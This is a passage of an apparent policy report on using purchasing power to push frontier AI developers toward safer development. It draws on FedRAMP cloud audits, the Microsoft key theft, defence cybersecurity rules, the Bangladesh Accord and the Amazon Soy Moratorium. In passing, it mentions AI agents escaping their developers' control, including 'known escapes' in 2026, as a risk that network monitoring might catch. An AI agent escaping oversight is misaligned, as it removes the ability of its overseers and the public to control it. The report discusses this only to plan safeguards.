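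Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX has grown since May. Under agreements running into 2029, Anthropic may pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceX is both a competitor of Anthropic's and one of its most important suppliers, but the Herfindahl index is calculated as if the two companies were independent.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge the risk of another joint failure when the developers don't explain what happened. He wants them to disclose more about the infrastructure behind each model. Karstens is less confident that asking suppliers will work, and would rather use several and monitor them himself. On 3 September, a company that kept Grok as its backup for Claude had trouble with both, so monitoring alone would not have been enough.

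## Cloud security: the closest precedent

The outages of 3 September left customers guessing about machines they could not see. Buyers of cloud services, which run software and store data on a supplier's computers, have faced this problem for much longer than AI buyers and have made more progress on it. Big cloud suppliers now treat outside security audits as a routine part of business. In the United States, this is due in large part to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP).

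### How FedRAMP works

In 2011 the Obama administration told federal agencies to use cloud services wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. At the time each agency vetted services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. The administration created FedRAMP so that one review could serve every agency, a principle known as "do once, use many times", according to ProPublica's March 2026 investigation of the program.

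Suppose a company wants to sell document storage to the Department of Agriculture. Under FedRAMP's original route, the service first gets an impact level of low, moderate or high. The level depends on how much harm would follow if somebody stole the information, altered it or made it unavailable, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that draws lessons for AI from federal cybersecurity rules. Each level has a baseline, or minimum set of controls, from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a specific safeguard, such as encrypting data while it travels between servers.

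The company then hires an independent assessor, approved by FedRAMP, to check the controls. The department, as the company's sponsor, reads the assessor's report and grants an authority to operate if it accepts the remaining risk. FedRAMP's office reviews the file and lists the service on a public marketplace. Another agency can then rely on the same file instead of starting again. Meanwhile, under continuous monitoring, the company must keep scanning for weaknesses, fix them and undergo a new assessment every year.

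This route was slow. FedRAMP authorised fewer than 350 services in its first ten years, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, and in 2024 an authorisation took more than a year on average. *FedRAMP History and the Road to 20x*, an unsigned page on a vendor's website, puts the typical cost at $1 million to $3 million, but this figure is only a rough guide.

### Faster approvals since 2025

In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a redesigned process called 20x. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) explains that a company no longer needs an agency sponsor, because FedRAMP's office reviews the first request itself. Automated checks replace much of the paperwork, and the company shares the results in a format that agency software can read.

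GSA, which runs FedRAMP, estimated that authorisation time had fallen to about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). That estimate probably excludes the time a company spends preparing before it submits its file, which was often years under the old process.

Most of the early growth came from the original route, where reviews now took 30 days or less. FedRAMP (2025) counted 118 authorisations in the first ten months of fiscal 2025, compared with 49 in all of fiscal 2024. Only four of the 118 came through the 20x pilot, according to GSA (2025). The pilot's second phase, which prioritised AI products among others, drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) granted the first authorisations on 6 March 2026 and six more by 27 April. The total number of authorised services passed 500 in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits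 500 Authorized Cloud Services*.

FedRAMP achieved this with about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff and contractors told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA said its oversight had grown stronger. Automation or lighter scrutiny could explain the speed. Determining which would require comparing breaches at services authorised before and after the change.

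The government has also changed how it describes what an authorisation means. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House expected FedRAMP to test suppliers' security claims itself. GSA now describes its role as ensuring that agencies have enough information to judge the risk, but many agencies lack the staff to do that.

### Audits for private customers

Private companies usually ask a cloud supplier for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists any tests that failed.

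A SOC 2 report contains far more information than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the two share some weaknesses. The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, describes the system the auditor will examine, and designs its own controls to meet the criteria.

Many customers add their own questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SSCF v1.0* describes "endless vendor questionnaires", each of which needs a separate set of answers. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, has tried pooled audits, in which several customers examine the company together. This spreads the cost of a close inspection, and one customer may ask a question that the others would have missed. AI buyers could easily do the same, because a handful of developers supply most of them.

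### The Pentagon's move away from self-assessment

The US Department of Defense at first let suppliers declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. Schoemaker reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found many of the required controls missing, including some of the most basic. The department responded by creating three levels of assessment, assigning low confidence to a supplier's self-assessment, medium confidence to a department review of the supplier's security plan, and high confidence to an on-site inspection.

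The department also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required most suppliers to get an outside assessment before winning a contract. Suppliers and government agencies objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would in effect decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. The department then cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

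The draft rule that Schoemaker examined in May 2024 put the annual cost of a self-assessment at about $14,300 per company and the cost of outside certification at about $37,000. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year, excluding the cost of the security itself.

Yet self-assessment, the cheaper method, worked badly. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% said they complied based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Most of the companies got their own assessments wrong even though they risked losing contracts over security. AI buyers should expect vendors' self-assessments to be no more reliable.

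### Why suppliers complied

FedRAMP controls access to a large market. Cloud companies were competing for billions of dollars in federal business, and a listing on the FedRAMP marketplace was free advertising, even for a service still under review. The Pentagon enlarged the market by requiring its contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards. A supplier that failed to meet them could therefore lose defence contractors as customers, as well as federal agencies.

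The leverage condition from earlier in the report, R × Δp × s > C, shows how strong this incentive was. Take an invented supplier with $20 million a year in federal and defence sales. If refusing FedRAMP's demands raises its chance of losing those sales by 90 percentage points, and it can replace only a tenth of them, it expects to lose

$20 million × 0.9 × 0.9 = $16.2 million

Even at $3 million, the authorisation is cheap by comparison, and the company can show it to every agency.

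Suppliers also had legal reasons to take the rules seriously. In 2021 the Justice Department promised to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresented their security. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of misleading agencies about a cloud platform's compliance with FedRAMP. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

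Schoemaker argues that federal rules reach private customers too, because companies often extend the practices they adopt for government to their commercial business. He cites a description of NIST's cybersecurity framework as the worldwide "de facto standard". That phrase comes from NIST's own summary of public comments, so it is weak evidence of how widely the framework is used, and it doesn't show how well companies follow it.

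### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. FedRAMP had authorised the government version of the service.

The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts. When somebody logs in, Microsoft's system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing old keys by hand that year after a large outage and had no automatic system for replacing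 them. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's business email also accepted it because of a second flaw.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft never found out how the hackers got the key, and it took more than six months to correct a public statement that wrongly suggested it knew.

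The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the break-in through an alert it had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert monitored a log of who had opened which mailbox, and only customers who paid for a premium licence could see that log. After the department called, Microsoft traced the other 21 victims.

FedRAMP's controls had not prevented any of this. The Board asked NIST to revise its catalogue of controls to better account for attacks on cloud identity systems, and recommended special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents. An approved product had failed because of how its maker handled a key internally, which is more like a failure of development safety than a fault in a feature the customer uses.

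By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had stopped charging customers extra for detailed security logs. The Board wanted every cloud company to do the same and to keep records of all access to customers' business data for at least six months. It noted that such logs were still not available for every type of critical business data customers kept in the cloud.

Microsoft also began a broader overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve its basic security. He was a member of the Board that had just criticised Microsoft, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it. But these improvements followed a national scandal and a government inquiry, and there is little sign that agencies had to switch vendors to get them.

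### Approval despite the doubts

Another Microsoft product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), shows how a purchasing requirement can become less effective. GCC High holds some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon used it throughout the department. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved through the system. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but that Microsoft never produced them in enough detail. Microsoft replied that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams and that the company had provided comprehensive documentation in other forms.

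FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review, held 18 technical sessions with the company, and gave up in October 2023. Microsoft then sought help from its customer. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side against FedRAMP. Her department had already deployed the product and could not easily remove it. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and said this had nothing to do with the review.)

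A new team restarted the review in 2024 and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, mainly because a refusal would disrupt the agencies already using it. In the leverage condition, R was still enormous, but Δp had fallen almost to zero because Microsoft knew that its customers would stay. FedRAMP had allowed agencies to use the product during the review, so each month of delay made a refusal harder.

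FedRAMP could not rely on outside assessors in place of its own review. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had admitted privately that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise a paying client in writing. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and GSA denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict for professional auditors. Still, FedRAMP's need for private warnings alongside the official reports shows that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest in practice.

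### JPMorgan Chase's open letter

In April 2025 JPMorgan Chase, one of the world's largest private buyers of software, complained publicly about software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet instead of installing. Its chief information security officer wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that several of its suppliers had suffered security incidents over three years, and that the bank had to cut some of them off from its systems.

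Opet blamed fierce competition for pushing suppliers to release new features before they are secure. He asked them to give security at least as much priority as new products and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work, saying that annual compliance checks were not enough. He urged other customers to reject products that connect directly to a company's internal systems without better protection. The letter contained no deadline and no threat to drop any supplier.

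Shashoua (2025), in *Third-Party Risk Alarm*, described the buzz the open letter caused at and after that year's RSA Conference, a large security event. In *Some Thoughts Pat Opet's open letter*, a security practitioner writing as defensiblesystems hoped that other large buyers would follow the bank's example.

The clearest result is a new standard, published by the Cloud Security Alliance in September 2025, that lists security features SaaS suppliers should offer their customers. The Alliance's *Introducing the SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF) v1.0* cites the letter as having highlighted "exactly this issue". Security leaders from two other companies, MongoDB and GuidePoint Security, drove the project, so the letter may have helped along work that others wanted to do anyway. A draft questionnaire followed in December, but suppliers fill it in themselves, a method that did not work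 for the Pentagon.

JPMorgan also revised its own contract terms that month, and its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists the changes. Suppliers must now collect security logs centrally, check traffic leaving their networks, and regularly run exercises such as red teaming. These demands are stronger than the letter's because they apply through contracts. But the bank revises the document regularly and might have made the changes without Opet's campaign. It also dropped an explicit duty for suppliers to tell it about fraud and threats, and left its rules on third-party software unchanged.

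### What carries over to frontier AI

Cloud customers had a direct interest in better security because the stolen emails were their own. AI buyers have the same interest when a developer stores their data, but they have much less reason to care about development safety, because most of the losses from a failure would fall on others. Cloud security was poor in places even though the buyers bore the losses, so AI buyers can't expect to get better results on development safety.

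The buyer's interest and the public's overlap most in ordinary network security. A developer that checks all the traffic leaving its network, as JPMorgan requires, makes it harder for a thief to steal a customer's files or a model's weights. It might also notice an escaping AI agent sooner. The benefit depends on which systems the control covers. A FedRAMP assessment covers the service that handles government data, but may not cover the computers on which the developer trains its next model. Buyers could ask developers to extend the same assessment to every system that holds a frontier model's weights. This would cost the developer much less than delaying a release, and assessors already know how to do most of the work.

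Cloud buyers could also cite a catalogue of controls that NIST had spent years developing. No equivalent exists for dangerous AI capabilities. Schoemaker noted in 2024 that NIST's AI risk management framework was voluntary and imposed no requirements, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose most of its own controls. Even a mature catalogue can fail to cover an important weakness, as Microsoft's stolen key showed.

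The third advantage was a common mandate. A 2002 law required agencies to protect their information systems, including those run by contractors, and FedRAMP later gave cloud suppliers a single approval process for the whole government. GSA's new clause is the closest equivalent for AI, but it mostly protects government data and product quality. The government also has less to offer now, since federal sales were worth a great deal to cloud companies but matter little to Anthropic.

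Schoemaker bases his advice for AI on the cybersecurity record. He wants the government to group AI systems by risk and reserve expensive audits for the riskiest. The White House guidance in force when he wrote applied the same requirements to an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and the AI that guides a missile. He recommends training purchasing staff before new rules take effect, because the Pentagon made its cybersecurity rules mandatory by 2017 but did not formalise training until 2020. He also recommends writing incident reporting into contracts and letting agencies share the reports, since a flaw in one widely used model can affect many agencies.

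He supports private auditors as long as the government makes the final decision and a central office of experts supervises them. The GCC High case suggests adding a deadline, so that agencies can't come to depend on a product while its review drags on, and having someone other than the supplier choose and pay the auditor.

He expects outside audits to work for AI because an auditor would examine a single product, as in FedRAMP, and not a company's practices as a whole, as in CMMC. This part of his argument needs adjusting for frontier developers, because a product audit would miss most of development safety. But much of CMMC's difficulty came from having to assess tens of thousands of suppliers, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Even if a thorough audit of one developer cost $10 million a year, auditing ten would cost $100 million, a small fraction of the $1.8 billion the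 Pentagon's plan would have added to its suppliers' assessment bills.

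## Anti-sweatshop campaigns in clothing and electronics

Clothing buyers have little personal stake in factory safety, unlike cloud customers, whose own data was at risk. If a fire kills workers at one factory, the retailer can order from another. Anti-sweatshop campaigners have therefore had to give buyers a reason to care about harm to strangers, and campaigners for safer AI development would have to do the same.

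Campaigners rarely have direct influence over a factory, so they press a company or institution that values its reputation to press its suppliers. For example, American students can't do much about a factory in Honduras, but they can embarrass their own university. The university can threaten the clothing company that pays to use its name, and the company can change how the factory treats its workers.

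### The campaign against Russell Athletic

US universities earn money by licensing their names and logos to companies that make sweatshirts and caps. After student protests in the late 1990s, many universities added a code of conduct on working conditions to these licences. In 2000, students, university administrators and labour experts founded the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) to investigate whether factories follow the codes. Its member universities help fund it, and it takes no money from the clothing companies.

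The WRC's best-known case involved Russell Athletic, a brand owned by Fruit of the Loom. According to Anner (2022), in *Bargaining for Decent Work and Beyond*, workers at the company's Jerzees de Honduras factory formed a union in 2008 to represent its 1,800 employees. Contract talks stalled, and in October the company announced it would close the plant, citing economic reasons. The WRC investigated and concluded that management wanted to get rid of the union, which would violate Honduran law and the universities' codes. Russell denied this.

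United Students Against Sweatshops, a national student group, organised three speaking tours on which dismissed workers asked universities to suspend their licences with Russell until it recognised the union. The University of Miami was the first to end its contract, in December 2008. The University of Michigan followed in February 2009 on the advice of its labour-standards committee. Michigan in the World's *Ending the Business of Injustice* reports that the committee was troubled that Russell had kept almost none of the promises it made after an earlier dispute. By Anner's count, about 110 universities eventually ended their licences or let them lapse.

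The company gave way in November 2009. It agreed to open a unionised factory near the old one and, as the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported, to rehire 1,200 former workers. It also agreed to contribute to a workers' welfare fund, give union representatives access to all its Honduran factories, and stay neutral when workers there tried to organise. A committee of union and company representatives would oversee the agreement, and either side could take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration.

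The leverage condition, R × Δp × s > C, helps explain why this worked. The universities were probably a small part of Fruit of the Loom's business, since Anner reports that 40% of its clothing is sold through Walmart. But Δp was high, because the universities were leaving over a specific demand and would come back if the company met it. They could also easily license another clothing maker, which made the threat believable. s was high too, because a company that loses the right to sell Michigan sweatshirts can't sell them to anyone else. And C was modest, since the students only wanted the company to reopen one factory and respect unions.

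The agreement had effects beyond one factory. The new plant took 18 months to get its first union contract, but by the end of 2021 unions had 22 contracts in Honduras's export factories. These covered 50,625 workers, including about 44% of the country's garment workers.

Most of the campaign's gains at Fruit of the Loom lasted about 15 years, until the company found it cheaper to buy from factories elsewhere. Between April and December 2025 it closed its last three unionised factories in Honduras and laid off about 4,000 people, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Factory closures in Central America devastate garment workers and unions*. The company blamed weaker demand and competition from Asian imports. Chua (2025), in *Closure of unionised Fruit of the Loom factories a 'form of union-busting'*, reported that the only one of its six Honduran sewing factories not marked for closure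 was the only one without a union. That supports the union's suspicion of union-busting, although Hanesbrands closed its Honduran factories over the same period, which suggests that the economic pressure was real. The 2009 agreement did not explicitly forbid closures.

### What voluntary audits miss

Two organisations investigated the Jerzees factory and at first reached opposite conclusions. The Fair Labor Association (FLA), whose members include clothing companies such as Fruit of the Loom, decided in 2009 that the workers had not proved their case "beyond a shadow of a doubt". An outside consultant, Adrián Goldin, then found serious flaws in the FLA's investigation. Its investigator had interviewed many workers inside the factory, sometimes in groups, and a plant manager stood outside the door part of the time. The FLA reversed its finding but never recommended reopening the factory.

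Many clothing brands rely on audits to enforce their voluntary codes of conduct. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Locke, Qin and Brause analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. They found that conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. The study had no comparison group of unaudited factories, so conditions might have been even worse without the audits. But it shows that a large, well-funded programme can inspect factories for years without improving conditions at most of them. Conditions improved more where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work and raise quality.

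Factories with similar audit scores can also have very different working conditions. Locke and Romis (2007) compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar scores. One paid better and gave its workers more control over how they did their jobs, while the other relied on closer supervision and more overtime.

Audit results also depend on who does the audit and who pays for it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same person had inspected the factory before, or when the team had less training. The study is observational, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways that affect the results.

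In the best experiment on this question, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test changes to pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The regulator could punish the plants, so better information might achieve less where nobody is willing to act on it.

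### Foxconn and Electronics Watch

Apple invited the Fair Labor Association (FLA) to inspect its largest supplier, Foxconn, in early 2012, after several years of bad publicity about suicides and long hours at Foxconn's Chinese plants. The FLA inspected three factories, surveyed more than 35,000 workers, and found at least 50 violations of Chinese law or its own code, including working weeks of more than 60 hours at busy times. Foxconn promised to bring its hours within the legal limit by July 2013. In its final check in December 2013, the FLA found that Foxconn had completed almost all the planned improvements, but that many employees still worked more than the 36 hours of overtime a month that Chinese law allows.

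The remaining problem was overtime, which rises partly because customers launch new phones and want millions of them quickly. A factory can install better ventilation by itself, but to shorten hours during a launch it must hire more people or deliver later, and the customer may not accept the extra cost or delay.

Public bodies also buy a lot of electronics, but few can afford to investigate a factory in Asia. Since 2015 many have pooled this work through Electronics Watch, a non-profit modelled on the WRC. Cities, universities and hospitals pay a membership fee and add standard terms to their contracts for computers and other equipment. The terms require the supplier to identify the factories involved and help resolve violations. Local organisations interview workers for Electronics Watch away from the factory, so that managers can't listen. After one investigation in Thailand, the manufacturer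 Cal-Comp repaid recruitment fees to thousands of migrant workers, some of whom had gone into debt to get their jobs.

Pooled monitoring gives a small buyer an investigator it could never afford alone, something the GovAI Coalition's members still lack. But a reseller or computer brand still has to pass the buyer's demand on to the manufacturer.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Campaigners had proposed a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh's garment factories well before the country's worst industrial disaster. Gap helped write it but decided in October 2012 to rely on its own inspections instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups.

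On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in the Dhaka area that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026) reports that workers had seen cracks in the walls the day before but were told the building was safe. Within three weeks, 43 brands and retailers from 13 countries had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. A campaign aimed first at H&M and then at its competitors helped get the companies to sign, according to WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). By July 2015, 220 brands had signed.

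The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) covered all of a brand's suppliers in the country but concentrated on the most important. It called for inspections, repairs and fire-safety training at factories that together made at least about 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi production. The brand's other major or long-term suppliers also had to accept inspections and make repairs, and the two groups together made up at least about 65% of production.

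| | Typical voluntary audit | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Brand's own staff, or a firm paid by the brand or factory | Engineers working for the Accord |
| Results | Usually confidential | Published for each factory |
| Workers' role | Interviews, often inside the factory | Unions help run the programme, and workers can file complaints |
| If a factory won't make repairs | The brand decides what to do | Signatories must stop buying from it |
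| If a brand breaks its promises | Bad publicity | Unions can take it to arbitration |
| Cost of repairs | Usually left to the factory | Brand must make sure the factory can afford them |

The Accord was much stronger than separate codes of conduct because it required brands to stop buying from factories that refused to make safety improvements. A factory that failed one brand's audit could often find another customer with lower standards, but a factory that refused to install fire doors under the Accord could lose all the signatories as customers at once.

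FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reported that more than 100 engineers were monitoring over 1,600 factories and carrying out up to 500 follow-up inspections a month, or roughly one per factory every three to four months.

The unions twice used their right to arbitration, accusing two fashion brands of failing to make factories fix hazards on time and of not ensuring that the factories could pay for the work. Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) announced the end of the cases that July. One brand, unnamed under the settlement, agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL. Of that, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each. This wouldn't pay for major structural work, but it showed other brands that breaking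 their promises could cost them money.

Croucher, Houssart and colleagues argued in *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (2018) that the Accord's legal force was the main reason for its success. That is plausible, but the Accord also had more engineers, publicity and brands than earlier efforts, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

### What the Accord achieved and who runs it now

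In May 2020, after a long legal battle, the Accord had to close its operation in Bangladesh. The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the inspections the following month. Brands, unions and manufacturers' associations each have six of the 18 seats on its board, according to the International Accord, which oversees the brands' commitments. Factory owners therefore now help govern the inspections of their own factories, which makes the inspectors less independent. The brands still have legally binding duties to the unions.

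By 31 March 2026, engineers had confirmed repairs for 80% of the 154,743 hazards that inspectors had recorded at factories covered by the current agreement, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Progress was slower on some of the most important repairs. Engineers had confirmed 92% of electrical repairs, but only 74% of repairs to escape routes, 54% to fire alarms and 52% to sprinklers and other fire-suppression systems. Repairs lag partly because new factories keep joining and inspectors keep finding new hazards. A factory can fix many loose wires and still have no working fire alarm, so the number of completed repairs is a poor measure of how safe it is.

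The Accord's successor in Bangladesh covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers in September 2026, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Across Bangladesh and Pakistan, 300 brands had signed the wider International Accord, more than had signed any earlier version. The Bangladesh agreement was due to expire on 31 December 2026, and TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reported in the autumn that preparations for renewal talks had begun.

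### Effects on wages and jobs

Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, found dramatic gains for Bangladeshi workers only in building safety. The Accord did not set wages. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) compared garment workers with other Bangladeshi workers before and after Rana Plaza, and found that working conditions in the garment industry improved. But their study measures the combined effect of everything that changed after the disaster, including a large rise in the minimum wage, so it can't isolate the Accord's effect.

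A randomised trial gives clearer evidence about a narrower measure. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a trial conducted with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival programme that mostly North American companies had set up without the unions. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance began enforcing this rule at a randomly chosen group of the trial's 84 factories. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, without any apparent loss of wages, jobs or productivity. Only well-managed factories improved, and workers at badly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs.

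Campaigns can also raise pay. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compares wage changes at targeted textile, footwear and clothing plants in Indonesia with those at other plants during the 1990s, when activists were targeting Nike, Adidas and Reebok. Wages rose much more at the targeted plants, and the study found no significant effect on employment. But profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close. An earlier version estimated that the campaigns and a higher minimum wage together raised unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants by about 50%. The comparison can't fully rule out other differences between the two groups, but it is good evidence that buyers could afford to pay more.

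In Honduras, Anner's team surveyed 387 workers and found that those with a union contract earned about 7% more than those whose factories had only voluntary inspections. They were also more likely to have a choice about overtime. Unions helped run the survey, and they may have found it easier to organise at large factories that already paid more, so the contracts may not explain the whole difference.

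Better pay and conditions are hard to keep when buyers can go elsewhere. In November 2026, after a month of street protests, Bangladeshi garment workers won a 36% rise in the minimum wage. Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain* reported that the manufacturers' association blamed the unrest for the loss of $254 million in confirmed orders to other countries. The association's president said, however, that in many cases production may have moved within Bangladesh. Factory owners estimated that the new wage would add 5 to 15 cents to the cost of each garment, and feared that brands would refuse to pay the extra cost.

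Brands could afford much of this. Anner calculated that, of the $9.16 retail price of a Honduran cotton T-shirt in 2022, the workers who made it received 36 cents and the retailer's mark-up was $5.53. An extra 15 cents for the workers would be less than 2% of the retail price but would raise their earnings from the shirt by 42%. When auditors demand better conditions while the brand's purchasing department demands a lower price, the factory has a reason to hide problems. The Accord addressed this conflict for safety by requiring brands to make repairs affordable, but brands had no equivalent duty on wages.

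### Complaints and published findings

Workers often know about a danger long before an inspector does. At Rana Plaza, workers saw the cracks but had no union or complaints system, so they could tell only the managers who wanted them back at their machines. IndustriALL counts more than 1,831 complaints resolved through the Accord's procedures. That count doesn't show how serious the complaints were or how many workers were too afraid to make one, but each complaint gave inspectors information that a scheduled visit might have missed.

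Publishing inspection findings lets outsiders press a brand on problems it would rather ignore. In 2026 the fashion company Hugo Boss did not renew its membership of the Pakistan Accord, a sister programme that began in 2023. Campaigners searched the published repair plans and found that goods and lockable gates were blocking exit routes at one of its suppliers. They protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London on the anniversary of Rana Plaza, as FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported. In October the company said it would rejoin the following January, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The protests may not have been decisive, since the company attributed its decision to discussions with the Accord, suppliers and others in the industry, but campaigners would have had little to protest about if the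 findings had been confidential.

### Why AI developers are harder to push

Clothing brands have more bargaining power than the factories that supply them. Many factories can sew the same T-shirt, so a brand that drops one can soon find another, while the factory may lose a large part of its income. In AI, the suppliers have more power because a few developers sell to thousands of customers. Anyone adapting the Accord for AI would therefore have to replace its main threat, the loss of every signatory's orders, with one that works on a much stronger supplier.

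The Russell campaign is a closer parallel because many small customers changed the behaviour of a large company. They relied on one trusted investigator and made one specific demand. But each university owned a name that the company could not get anywhere else, whereas most AI buyers can offer only money.

The proposal for a binding agreement in Bangladesh attracted few companies until a disaster killed more than 1,100 people in one morning. The known escapes of AI agents in 2026 did far less visible damage, so AI campaigners would have to win over buyers before a similar disaster, which the campaigners in Bangladesh mostly failed to do.

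## Corporate pledges on deforestation and renewable electricity

Environmental campaigners have sometimes won over buyers without a disaster like Rana Plaza. In 2006, Greenpeace took about three months to get the companies that bought 90% of the Amazon's soy to refuse any grown on newly cleared land. Their agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, lasted almost 20 years and cut deforestation substantially. Many other corporate pledges on forests and renewable electricity have achieved much less.

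### How the Soy Moratorium began

In April 2006 Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon*, a report that blamed deforestation on the American grain traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM and on the European companies they supplied. *Brazil's Beef and Soy Moratoria on Deforestation* (Rausch and Gibbs, 2022) describes how activists protested at McDonald's restaurants in Britain and, a few days later, at the Amsterdam port where Cargill's Amazon soy was arriving. Within hours of the protests, McDonald's agreed to stop using Amazon soy in the Chicken McNuggets it sold in Europe.

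Shoppers rarely know where the soy in their food comes from, so Greenpeace used a famous restaurant chain to put pressure on Cargill, a trader few of them had heard of. Cargill first offered to make sure its suppliers obeyed Brazil's forest law, but Greenpeace wanted more and kept protesting. Two months of talks with Cargill followed, and in July two associations of traders announced the moratorium. It was meant to last two years, but the parties kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

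The traders had a lot of power over farmers because they both financed and bought their crops. A farmer who planted soy on newly cleared land could lose a loan and almost every potential buyer.

### Satellites and a shared blacklist

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks. Each year, the group mapped soy fields in the main growing areas and compared them with the government's satellite record of forest loss. If soy was growing on land cleared after the cut-off date (originally July 2006, later July 2008), the group looked up the owner in a public property registry and blacklisted the farm. Traders had to stop buying from blacklisted farms, and independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year.

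In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch cites the group's own estimate that the monitoring covered 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, although it checked only clearings larger than 25 hectares.

The rule was also easy to follow, because it applied only to the soy field, not the whole farm. Most farmers could expand onto land cleared years earlier. But a farmer could cut down forest for cattle and still sell soy from an older field. In the state of Mato Grosso, traders excluded only 115 properties, while forest was cleared illegally on at least 627 soy properties during the same period, according to *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015).

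### How much forest it saved

Gibbs and colleagues used satellite maps to find out what kind of land new soy fields had replaced. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%, even though farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy.

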